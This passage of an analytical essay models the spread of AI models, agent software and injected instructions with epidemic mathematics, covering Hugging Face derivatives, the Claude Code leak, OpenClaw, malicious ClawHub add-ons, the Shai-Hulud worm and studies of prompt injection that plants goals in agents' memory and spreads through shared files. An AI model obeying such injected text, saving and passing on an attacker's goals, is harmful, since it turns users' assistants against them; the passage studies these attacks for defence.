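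Many of those few are probably the original developers' own instruction versions. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) lists the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, and at least 15 are instruction or chat versions from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. Counting these as sources would lower R to below 0.21. Other errors likely make R too low, because somebody who fine-tunes a hobbyist's model may name the famous base model as the parent, and people who never publish their intermediate versions leave gaps in the tree.

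Unsloth, an account that republishes other developers' models in formats that are easier to fine-tune, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Constellation Research's summary of the site's August 2026 figures. A fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of Qwen may count as a derivative of Unsloth's model. Unsloth's republishing is onward transmission, since its copy would remain if Alibaba, Qwen's developer, deleted its own page. But because Unsloth is one central account supplying thousands of people, it is hard to distinguish from a second publisher.

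### Why Laufer and colleagues chose genetics

Laufer and colleagues take their methods from genetics and evolution, and hardly at all from epidemiology. This suits their question of what changes between a parent model and its child. The SIR model assumes that every infected host carries the same infection, whereas people make a fine-tune because they want it to differ from its parent. The tags also gave the researchers the family tree, so they did not need to infer transmission from an epidemic curve.

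The study treats a model's metadata, which covers its licence, languages, task and software, as the equivalent of DNA, and does not compare weights. It measures how much the words in each pair of models' metadata overlap, counting rare words more heavily. Related models resembled each other much more than random pairs did, and the resemblance weakened with the number of generations between them.

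Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite result, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. They conclude that fine-tuning changes models quickly and in consistent directions.

Another explanation, probably at least partly true, is that people fine-tune models with the same few programs, which write the same tags. About 30% of derivatives have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The largest families also dominate the comparison. A base model with 5,000 fine-tunes contributes about 12.5 million sibling pairs, while one with ten contributes 45.

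Parent and child models had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence too. It was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. Some uploaders were presumably breaking the original licence, and others may have picked a familiar name from a menu without much thought. If each generation changed licences independently at the same rate, about 39% of lines would have at least one change after three generations. Developers who rely on licence terms to control a model should expect more of its descendants to drop those terms with each generation.

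A parent model's documentation was also about twice as long as its child's on average. Derivatives listed fewer languages, most often just English. They may have become more specialised, or their uploaders may have left supported languages off the list.

### From Llama to Qwen

Meta's Llama family, whose first weights leaked in 2023, was the most popular starting point for new models in the second half of 2024. Lambert and Brand tracked derivatives of about 1,500 language models and found that Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% over roughly the same period.

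How far ahead Qwen is depends on the type of derivative. These are the totals in *hf derivatives monthly* for four organisations:

| Organisation | Base models | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Quantized | All derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 271 | 28,908 | 94,320 | 9,564 | 134,553 |
| Google | 350 | 32,433 | 38,865 | 3,187 | 74,703 |
| Black Forest Labs | 17 | 812 | 37,779 | 211 | 38,823 |
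| Meta | 72 | 21,056 | 13,225 | 3,597 | 38,818 |

Qwen has three and a half times as many derivatives as Meta, but 70% of them are adapters. It has only 1.4 times as many fine-tunes as Meta, and fewer than Google. Meta has slightly more derivatives per base model, 539 to Qwen's 497. A good part of Qwen's lead therefore comes from publishing more models, which in epidemic terms means more introductions. Nearly all derivatives of Black Forest Labs' image models are adapters.

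Published counts of Qwen derivatives vary by more than a factor of two. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000, or over 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. By August its stricter count was 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 across all platforms, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. By the end of November, Hugging Face's figure had passed 170,000, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

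Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, and the November figure implies a similar rate since then. If derivatives mostly came from earlier derivatives, with R above 1, the daily number should have climbed as the family grew. We would expect a steady number if people kept returning to Alibaba's own models, especially since Alibaba keeps releasing new ones.

Meta released few new models after the spring of 2025, yet about a tenth of new derivatives were still based on its models, so Llama's decline does not look like the extinction of a botnet variant with a lower R0. Base models do compete, because a developer usually picks one per project, but a developer with working Llama software has a reason to stay with Llama.

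### Why downloads do not count hosts

Downloads are the most quoted measure of a model's spread, but they don't equal the number of machines that have the model. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* gives Hugging Face's figures for January to July 2026: about 2.045 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

Lambert and Brand explain that a download is any request to the servers that hold the model files. Software companies run automatic tests that may fetch a small model every time a programmer changes a line of code. One machine that does this 20 times a day adds 7,300 downloads a year but is only one host. A cloud company can download a large model once, store it and use that copy to serve millions of customers. The count excludes copies from other sites, such as Alibaba's platform ModelScope.

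Both errors depend on model size. Small models take little compute to test with, so their counts are inflated. Companies mostly run the largest models from stored copies, so those models are undercounted. Comparisons between families can therefore mislead, because Qwen offers many small models and DeepSeek mostly large ones.

Usage data can contradict download counts. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, ranks the ten most used open models each month. Meta's share of the text these ten models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, because no Llama model was left in the top ten. Yet Meta's models had 227 million downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Lambert and Brand find that the available measures broadly agree on the overall trend. This is probably right for the rise of Chinese models as a group, but it doesn't help estimate the number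 of infected hosts, I, for a single model.

Download totals have also grown too fast to plausibly count people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads over the five years to August 2025. Qwen models alone had nearly as many downloads in seven months of 2026, while the number of new Qwen derivatives per day barely changed. Different counting methods may explain some of the difference, and much of the rest is probably machines downloading the same files again.

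### Forecasting the number of fine-tunes

Bhandari and colleagues tried to predict how many fine-tunes a model will eventually have. They borrowed a formula that Wang, Song and Barabási developed in 2013 for citations of scientific papers. If c is the number of fine-tunes t months after release,

c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the model ages. The "immediacy" μ determines how soon interest peaks, and the "longevity" σ determines how slowly it fades. The "relative fitness" λ measures how attractive the model is compared with others. Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1.

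Differentiating the formula makes it easier to compare with the epidemic models:

dc/dt = λp(t)(c + m)

where p(t) is a lognormal curve that rises after release and then falls. The term c + m means that existing fine-tunes attract more, as imitation does in the Bass equation, and m gets the process started, as Bass's p does. What is missing is the factor for people who have not yet adopted, 1 − F in Bass and S in SIR. Growth in those models ends because nobody is left to adopt or infect. In the citation model it ends because the base model gets old.

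That is the more sensible assumption for fine-tunes, because nobody knows how many people might fine-tune a given model, and Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks. The formula also has no removal term, which fits because few people delete what they have published. But only λ limits the total, and the fitted values of λ are a problem.

As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and c approaches e^λ − 1. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the published λ of 15.3 implies an eventual total of about 4.5 million fine-tunes, more than all the models on Hugging Face today. For one small Qwen model, the implied total is 1.7 billion. For OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-small, λ is about 294,605, and the implied total has roughly 128,000 digits. The curves may well fit the past data, but they do not reliably predict final totals.

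The fit failed outright for ten of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes. All ten have the same three parameter values, so the fitting program probably returned its starting guesses. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failures to irregular growth. All ten models also came out in July 2024 or later, so each had at most about seven monthly counts, though forecasts would have been most useful for these newer models.

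From 20 days of data, they forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand recorded 24.8 million in May 2026, sixteen months after the model's release, so the forecast was more than fifty times too high.

Simple exponential growth has also been a poor predictor of the number of models on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that the number was doubling every 22 weeks in 2022, and a count in March 2023 confirmed the trend. If it had continued, the site would now have more than 60 million models. It has a little over 3 million, and since mid-2025 the doubling time has been about two years.

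The concentration of fine-tunes in a few models did hold up in Bhandari and colleagues' data. Of 4,121 models with fine-tunes, 52 accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes. A forecaster would gain more from predicting which new releases will join that group than from fitting a better curve for the average model.

### Synthetic data as an infection

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* puts models themselves into the SIR compartments. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained on other models' output. The infection is AI-written text, which passes between models and collections of training data, much as malaria passes between mosquitoes and people. Contaminated models add text to the training data, and new models trained on that data become contaminated too.

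Write D for data collections and M for models. Each has an infection rate β, a rate γ at which people filter the data or retrain the model, and a rate μ at which it goes out of use. Then

R0 = √(β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)))

R0 is a square root because a circuit from data to model and back takes two steps. In the baseline scenario R0 is 2.62, so each contaminated collection leads to about 6.9 (2.62²) other contaminated collections per circuit. R0 is 1.10 in an optimistic scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one.

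A collection counts as infected when its share of AI-written text is high enough to do measurable damage. The paper never gives a value for this threshold, and correctly notes that it does not appear in the formula for R0. But the infection and removal rates do appear, and measuring them requires deciding which collections are infected. A 1% threshold and a 50% threshold would give different rates, and so a different R0.

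The calibration has little data behind it, and the paper calls it illustrative. The data infection rate comes from six estimates of how common AI text was between 2023 and 2025. The removal rate for data is roughly the share of AI text that detectors catch (85%) times the share of platforms that use them (12%). That product is a fraction of text, and it is a monthly rate only if every platform that uses detectors checks all its text once a month. The model infection rate is the product of estimates of how often developers retrain and how much of their data comes from the web.

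The parameters don't quite match the data they were based on. The six estimates imply that AI text grows by about 10% a month, doubling every seven months. With the baseline parameters, the two-population equations produce infections that at first double about every four months. The two differ because the paper derived the data infection rate from a formula for a single population, which it acknowledges is an approximation. Keeping the removal rates and adjusting the infection rates to match the observed growth would lower R0 from 2.62 to about 1.9.

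The paper also reports experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In each of seven rounds, a fresh copy of GPT-2 was trained on a mixture of real text and text from the previous round's model. Damage is measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. Perplexity began at 33.5.

| Share of AI-written text in training | Perplexity after seven rounds |
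| --- | --- |
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

Damage rises slightly as the share of AI text grows, then enormously once no real text is left. This is good evidence that the share matters, but it gives little support to compartments. Under a low threshold, a model trained on 25% AI text and one trained on 100% would both count as infected, even though the second is far more damaged. The experiments also set the share of AI text by hand, so they could not measure how fast contamination spreads from one model to another.

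Another set of runs tested whether drawing the AI text from several models helps. When the training data was all AI text, using five sources reduced the damage by about 2 points out of 88, a difference of borderline statistical significance. There was no detectable benefit when half the text was real.

The equations also assume that every model contributes about equally to the common pool of text. The equations closely matched a simulation of individual models and data collections when this was true (R² of about 0.97), but R² fell to 0.29 when a fifth of the models had ten times the usual traffic. Actual use is probably even more uneven. At one point in 2025, two DeepSeek models processed three quarters of the text handled by OpenRouter's leading open models.

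## Copied agent software: Claude Code and OpenClaw

An agent scaffold is much smaller than the model it controls. The file that exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was about 60 megabytes. A home connection that needs more than 14 hours to send the largest LLaMA model could send this file in 24 seconds. A programmer can also read a scaffold's source code and write an equivalent program in another language, which nobody can do with a file of weights. But a scaffold is useless until somebody connects it to a model.

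### A machine and a model

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that depends on a language model. Its user writes to it through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a program on the user's machine, called the gateway, sends the message to the model along with the chat history and the list of permitted tools. To use a company's model, the owner has to give OpenClaw an API key, a secret code tied to an account with that company.

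A host for a scaffold is therefore a machine plus access to a model. A model provider could stop a million copies in a day by closing the accounts behind them, without touching anyone's machine, much as registering one domain stopped most copies of WannaCry. Nobody had this power over the leaked LLaMA weights. The effect might not last, because the program would still be on the disk and the machine's owner could enter a key from another provider. To keep the copies stopped, providers would have to act together and recognise the scaffold's requests among all the others they receive.

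Providers can't stop a copy that runs open weights on its owner's machine, because there is no account to close. OpenClaw can work this way. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), Nvidia's tool for deploying it, NemoClaw, can connect it to a model server on the same machine. Running a model locally requires better hardware, so there are fewer of these hosts. The number of copies that providers could stop depends on the share that use local models, but internet scans that look for OpenClaw's login page don't show which model each copy uses.

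### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the release mistakenly included a source map, a file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and published the code on X. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the code had more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic soon withdrew the package, but people had put copies on GitHub within hours.

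Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law. A fork on GitHub stays linked to the repository it came from, and GitHub used to disable all the forks whenever it disabled the parent. *A Better DMCA Process* explains that GitHub stopped because forks can differ a lot from their parents. Copyright owners now have to name each fork, with an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the owner alleges that most of the forks infringe as much as the parent does. GitHub had applied that exception to 438 repositories after an Anthropic notice in March 2025, and this time it disabled about 8,100.

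Anthropic later reduced its takedown claim to one repository and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. GitHub had disabled more than 80 times that many repositories. Some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, describe 8,100 separate takedown requests, but that figure appears to be the number of repositories disabled.

So 8,100 is a poor count of leaked copies. *Inside Claude Code* gives more than 40,000 forks, which is hard to reconcile with GitHub's figure unless the larger number includes forks of other uploads. Even the 97 repositories that Anthropic finally listed don't yield a reproduction number (R) by themselves. R for the 96 forks could be anywhere from zero, if all were made directly from the parent and none was forked again, to 95/96, if each was made from the one before. GitHub could settle the question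 because it records the parent of every fork. I would guess that R was near the bottom of that range, since most people fork the page they were sent to.

### What a takedown can remove

Programmers published AI-written versions of Claude Code on GitHub within 48 hours of the leak. Anthropic's takedown notices covered direct copies of the code but not these rewrites, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). The best-known rewrite, Claw-Code, began as a Python version that a programmer made overnight with agents built on OpenAI's Codex. According to Slashdot, the programmer wrote on GitHub that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

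The project's early README calls the result a "clean-room" rewrite. In clean-room work, one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new program. The same README describes a session that started with reading the original's structure, so the label is doubtful. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because copyright protects human authorship and Claude Code's creator has said that Claude Code writes all of its code.

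By June, Claw-Code had moved to the programming language Rust and had more than 193,000 stars and 109,000 forks, although its README recommended other projects for serious work (ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary*). The README also explained how to use local models (copy in Briteming's *claw code*, 2026), and someone who did so needed neither Anthropic's code nor an Anthropic account.

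Coding agents can now do such rewrites quickly, as Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) found in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They gave agents six open-source Python projects and asked for rewrites that still passed a fixed set of tests. Nobody edited the code by hand. In a first set of 15 runs on one project, the agents took a median of 18 minutes to rewrite the code and 15 minutes to repair it, and every rewrite passed.

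In another 54 runs, the agents had to redesign the projects from scratch. A standard tool for detecting copied code found less than 25% similarity to the original in 42 of the results, and 34 of those also passed the tests. In 22 cases, the similarity was no higher than the tool can report for two unrelated projects. Rewrites of the same original had a median similarity to each other of only 8%, so an investigator with only the code could not work out which projects descended from which.

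Chance affected similarity far more than the choice of agent did. Three identical runs on one project gave similarities of 48%, 2% and 39%. Anyone who wants a low score can therefore run the agent three times and publish the least similar result. In all 18 combinations of project and agent, at least one of the three runs scored below 25%.

These projects had at most about 10,000 lines, a fiftieth of Claude Code's length, and the tests covered only 20% to 58% of the original code. A complete working rewrite of Claude Code would be much harder. Still, the result undermines filters that identify every copy by one signature, the kind that worked best against a simulated Code Red, because each rewrite needs a new signature. A low similarity score also doesn't show whether the rewriter had seen the original.

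A takedown can remove exact copies from the sites where most people look, but not what people learned by reading them. In this case, that included Anthropic's plans for longer autonomous tasks and deeper memory, which Axios reported on the day of the leak.

### OpenClaw's growth

OpenClaw's developers wanted people to copy it, so the difficulty is in counting the copies. The star counts below come from *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), the counts of exposed instances from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), and all other figures from Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026). ClawHub is OpenClaw's public catalogue of add-ons, called skills, which are mostly written instructions for an agent.

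| Measure | Figure in 2026 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub stars | Over 360,000 by May | Accounts that bookmarked the project, whether or not anyone installed it |
| Commits | 16,832 in May | Changes to the source code |
| ClawHub listings | 65,175 on 22 June | Published add-ons, used or unused |
| ClawHub downloads | 62.3 million by 22 June | Requests for add-ons, by people or machines |
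| Exposed instances | 63,070 on 31 March | Copies that answered a probe from the internet |

None of these figures counts installations, but they all show that growth was extremely fast and then slowed. The catalogue nearly doubled in the 91 days to 22 June, but most of that growth came early. Of the add-ons still listed in June, people created about 850 a day in March and 500 a day in April. Between 22 June and 14 July, the catalogue gained about 200 a day. Commits fell by more than half from May to June.

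People normally install OpenClaw from the project's own pages, even when a friend recommended it, so R for the software is close to zero. The rise and fall described above would fit an epidemic that had run out of susceptible hosts, but it would also fit a Bass curve or a fashion.

Download counts include downloads by programs as well as by people. The median add-on had 515 downloads, yet 78% of add-ons had neither a star nor a comment. Programs that fetch the whole catalogue may account for many of the downloads of the least-downloaded add-ons.

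### Exposed instances, patching and abandonment

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from its own machine. Some owners open it to the internet, and security companies scan for these exposed instances. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 on 31 January by searching for the title of the control page. In early February, SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. By 12 February the count had passed 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). Better scanning probably explains some of this rapid increase.

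The late March counts of exposed instances cannot be combined. Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of Cato Networks looked up the number on Censys at a security conference and found almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week earlier. On 31 March, CyberDesserts also used Censys data but found 63,070, about an eighth as many, and concluded that exposure had fallen sharply since February. The lower figure is more credible because it covers only instances that Censys had identified from their responses and checked that day. A broader search can include old records and several entries for one machine.

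Exposure is also a poor measure of patching, because an owner who closes the gateway to the internet disappears from the scan but may still be running an old version. Keeping copies patched was hard. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). At that rate, an owner who updated once a month would have fallen nearly 190 advisories behind between updates. Claw Times reports that owners had to update each copy separately and that most had not.

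After an audit by the security company Trail of Bits found 24 flaws in OpenClaw, the developers fixed all those they could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Measuring how fast those fixes reached people's machines would take repeated scans that record version numbers, and the published counts are too inconsistent to give even a rough removal rate.

Evidence of abandonment is weaker still. A commentary summarised in ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) attributes the drop in discussion to security problems, the cost of constant model use and competition from larger companies. These explanations are plausible, but people may talk less about a program and still use it. The high running costs do suggest one way scaffolds differ from leaked weights, since a forgotten agent may run up a bill until its owner turns it off, while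 a file of weights costs nothing to keep.

### Harmful add-ons

Attackers started uploading malicious add-ons to ClawHub almost as soon as it became popular. The security company Koi examined 2,857 add-ons and found that 341 (12%) were malicious, and later raised its count to 824 as the catalogue grew (*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026)). Another group of analysts had attributed at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts by 5 February. One account had published 677 of them (*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026)). Many of these add-ons stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the API keys that agents use to reach their models.

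A survey cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026) found 157 malicious add-ons among 98,380, a far lower share than Koi found. The survey covered several registries and counted only add-ons whose malicious behaviour the researchers had confirmed. Koi's figure is for one catalogue during an attack, so the two results don't contradict each other.

This spread was almost purely source-driven, since a dozen accounts published the malicious add-ons and infected users did not publish more. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious add-ons used the same trick of asking the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first, which also suggests a few large campaigns. A handful of add-ons tried to rewrite an agent's goals to include spreading itself, but that is a different mechanism, and most of the harm did not depend on it.

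Closing twelve accounts would therefore probably have stopped most of the supply for a while. But a new publisher needed only an account more than a week old, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found attackers republishing the same add-ons under new names and accounts. Automatic scanning was also a weak barrier. Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge 180 add-ons and compared their judgments with the results from ClawHub's three scanners. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of the add-ons that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%.

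Of the 65,175 add-ons listed in June, 1,601 were no longer listed by mid-July. Their developers may have withdrawn some of them, so ClawHub removed at most that many.

### Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm needed no AI model to spread through npm, the registry where Anthropic had published Claude Code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for login credentials. It used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which other developers then installed. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September 2025. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number above 500.

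npm removed the infected packages and began to require a second proof of identity from developers who publish from their own machines, according to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*. Two months later a second version appeared anyway. Attackers uploaded the first infected packages between 21 and 23 November, and the public warning came on 24 November (mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub*). It reached 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025).

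The November figure of about 1,000 new GitHub repositories every half hour, reported in Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025), is a poor measure of the worm's spread because the repositories held stolen data, not copies of the worm. Unit 42 counted over 25,000 of them across about 350 users, or some 70 per user.

Here a reproduction number has a clear meaning. Take the package as the host. Suppose people install an infected version d times an hour, a fraction p of those installations expose credentials for publishing other packages, each set of credentials covers n clean packages, and the infected version stays available for τ hours. Then

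R = d × p × n × τ

The 796 packages averaged about 150 downloads an hour each. If one download in 10,000 exposed credentials and each set covered ten packages, R would pass 1 when infected versions stayed up for just under seven hours. The values of p and n are invented, and a few very popular packages raise the average, so the real limit could be quite different. The registry's reaction time still plays the same role as the blacklisting time for Code Red. The second proof of identity lowers p, because stolen credentials alone are no longer enough.

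Unlike Emotet, the worm had no central command server to seize. But every new infection depended on one registry, npm, which could delete an infected version for everyone at once. No one can do that with a program that people have copied to their own disks.

The Shai-Hulud worm and the forks differ in where each new copy came from. Each package that the worm infected could infect others without anyone deciding to pass it on, so a shorter τ would have prevented later infections. Most people who forked Claude Code or installed OpenClaw had gone looking for it, and deleting one person's copy would have prevented almost none of the others. The worm did not spread faster, though. GitHub users copied Claude Code within hours, and one of the rewrites reportedly gained 100,000 stars in a day, while Shai-Hulud took days to reach several hundred packages.

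## Instructions that pass from agent to agent

The Shai-Hulud worm was a program that spread when developers installed it, but an AI agent can be infected just by reading text. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. It doesn't reliably tell them apart, so it may obey an instruction that appears in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Many agents also keep a memory file, which they reread during later tasks. If the injected text leads an agent to save an instruction there and repeat it in what it writes, the next agent to read that writing may do the same.

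When an instruction passes from agent to agent, the infection is a state of the agent, and the model's weights and the scaffold's code don't change. Deleting the text from the agent's memory cures it completely but leaves no immunity, because the agent will probably respond the same way if it reads the text again. The SIR model, in which removal is permanent, is therefore a poor fit. A better starting point is the model Kephart and White used for floppy-disk viruses, in which a cleaned machine can catch the virus again.

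### A million agents in random pairs

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, arrived at almost the same equation for AI agents. They simulated up to a million agents, all running the open model LLaVA-1.5. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random, one to ask a question and the other to answer it. The questioner picked an image from its album and showed it to its partner, which saved a copy. At the start, one agent had a doctored image that made agents pick it from their albums and behave harmfully.

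Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects its partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance per round that a carrier loses the image. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The factor of 2 appears because an agent asks the question in only half of all rounds. A carrier therefore causes β/2 infections per round for 1/γ rounds, which gives R0 = β/(2γ). Gu and colleagues state that any defence that keeps β ≤ 2γ will contain the infection, which is the usual threshold of R0 = 1. Above it, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 1 − 1/R0, as it did for floppy disks.

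In the largest simulation, nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. This is slightly faster than the equation predicts. With perfect transmission and no recovery, it gives 2 ln(1,000,000), or about 28, rounds to infect half of them. A billion agents would take about 14 more rounds.

The close agreement between the simulation and the equation is not very informative, because both assume that agents pair at random. The recovery rate, γ, depended on album size. A full album dropped its oldest image when a new one arrived, so agents with larger albums stayed infected longer. For the same reason, the longer memories that developers have since given assistants should lower γ.

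### Assistants connected only by files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* replaces random pairs with a simulation closer to office work. Each simulated person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants cannot contact each other. One person asks an assistant to summarise a report and then draft a handover note, which a colleague's assistant later reads. The attacker controls one file at the start and chooses no further victims. In the main experiments, the attacker also runs an outside server that restores the instructions in full whenever an infected assistant writes a new file.

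The assistants ran in OpenClaw on one of four models. The researchers tuned the attack text separately for each model, then tested it without further changes in 36 new settings with 3 to 12 assistants each, twice per model. They counted an assistant as infected if its memory contained the attacker's goal, which ranged from a harmless preference for a drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

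| Model | Runs in which anyone caught it | Runs with a chain of at least four infections | Share of assistants infected | Chance of infection on reading an infected file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 38% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

The chain lengths are underestimates because many chains were still going when the simulation ended, as happened in 65 of the 69 DeepSeek runs included in that analysis.

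Of the DeepSeek assistants, 98% kept the goal, but only 71% kept both the goal and the instruction to pass it on. The 71% figure is better for estimating a reproduction number, since an assistant with the goal alone may behave badly without infecting others.

Most assistants that escaped infection did so because they never came across an infected file. When a clean assistant read a file, the file had an 18% to 55% chance of carrying the attack, depending on the model. Infected assistants often left the attack out of what they wrote, and Luna and Kimi included it only about half as often as the other two models. Assistants rarely left it out because they had forgotten it. Among 1,473 infected assistants, retention was close to 100% for as long as the researchers followed them, up to 15 time steps.

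Dangerous goals spread less well. When every goal was an attack on security, the share of infected assistants fell from 38% to 27% for Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek.

The attack also relies heavily on the outside server. Without it, each assistant had to reproduce the instructions unaided. When the researchers tested this on one smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack infected 21% of assistants and reached a third link in only 12% of runs. When assistants passed the text on, they mostly copied it well, but after the first link about 65% of the files assistants wrote omitted it. The server is therefore a weak point, like the one Emotet had. Blocking the server's address would make the attack much less infectious, though it would not remove the instructions from the memory of assistants already infected.

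### Measuring R among 30 assistants

Groups of 12 are too small to show an epidemic, so the researchers also built three settings with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps. They ran each setting once per model, starting with three infected files. By the end, the attack had reached 60–80% of the Luna assistants, 77–97% of the Kimi assistants and at least 90% of those running the other models.

They traced each infection to the last suspect file that the assistant had read beforehand, and counted how many others each assistant infected:

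| Model | R for assistants infected by step 15 | R for those infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| All four | 1.66 | not given | 0.79 |

These figures are rough because each model had only 19 to 30 early infections. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and leaving it out would lower Kimi's early R from 2.12 to about 1.4.

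They also aren't R0. Infected assistants almost never recovered, so each could keep infecting others until the run ended, and a longer run might have given a higher R. The size of the group also limited R. On average, 8.6 assistants per run were infected by step 15, and even if they had caused every infection among the other assistants, their R could hardly have been much above 3. The same attack might spread at quite a different rate in a company of 10,000 people.

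Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because each assistant catches the infection at most once, so the average number of onward infections over a whole run must be below 1. Here it was at most 0.9. With that average, chance alone would leave 41% infecting nobody and give the top 20% about 53% of the transmissions. The actual distribution was more uneven, except for Luna, whose top 20% caused 49%. The three biggest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run.

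With an R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79, the branching model from the first section gives each introduction a 64% chance of dying out. All three introductions should therefore die out in about a quarter of runs, yet all 12 runs produced an outbreak. The researchers had scheduled the file exchanges to keep outbreaks from dying out, with two to six separate routes to every assistant, so we can't use these runs to estimate how often a real release would die out.

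### Why growth looked linear

An R above 1 suggests exponential growth, but the number of infected assistants rose roughly in a straight line, by about one every two time steps. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to the limited number of file exchanges and the shrinking pool of clean assistants. With about 190 tasks spread over 60 steps, an infected assistant had to wait for its next turn, and then for somebody to read what it wrote. The median generation interval was 10 steps.

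The small population probably explains much of the rest. In the simplest model, new infections are proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the infected share. That product is 0.16 when 20% are infected, 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 again at 80%, so growth is fairly steady over most of the outbreak. Growth is exponential only earlier, while c is tiny. A run that starts with three infected assistants out of 30 has almost no exponential period, because the number infected can double only about three times before it reaches 30, compared with about twenty doublings in *Agent Smith*.

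So the straight line is weak evidence that an outbreak in a large organisation would grow slowly. Real file sharing might still slow it, because people mostly exchange files with the same few colleagues, as they once did with floppy disks.

### Files as a reservoir

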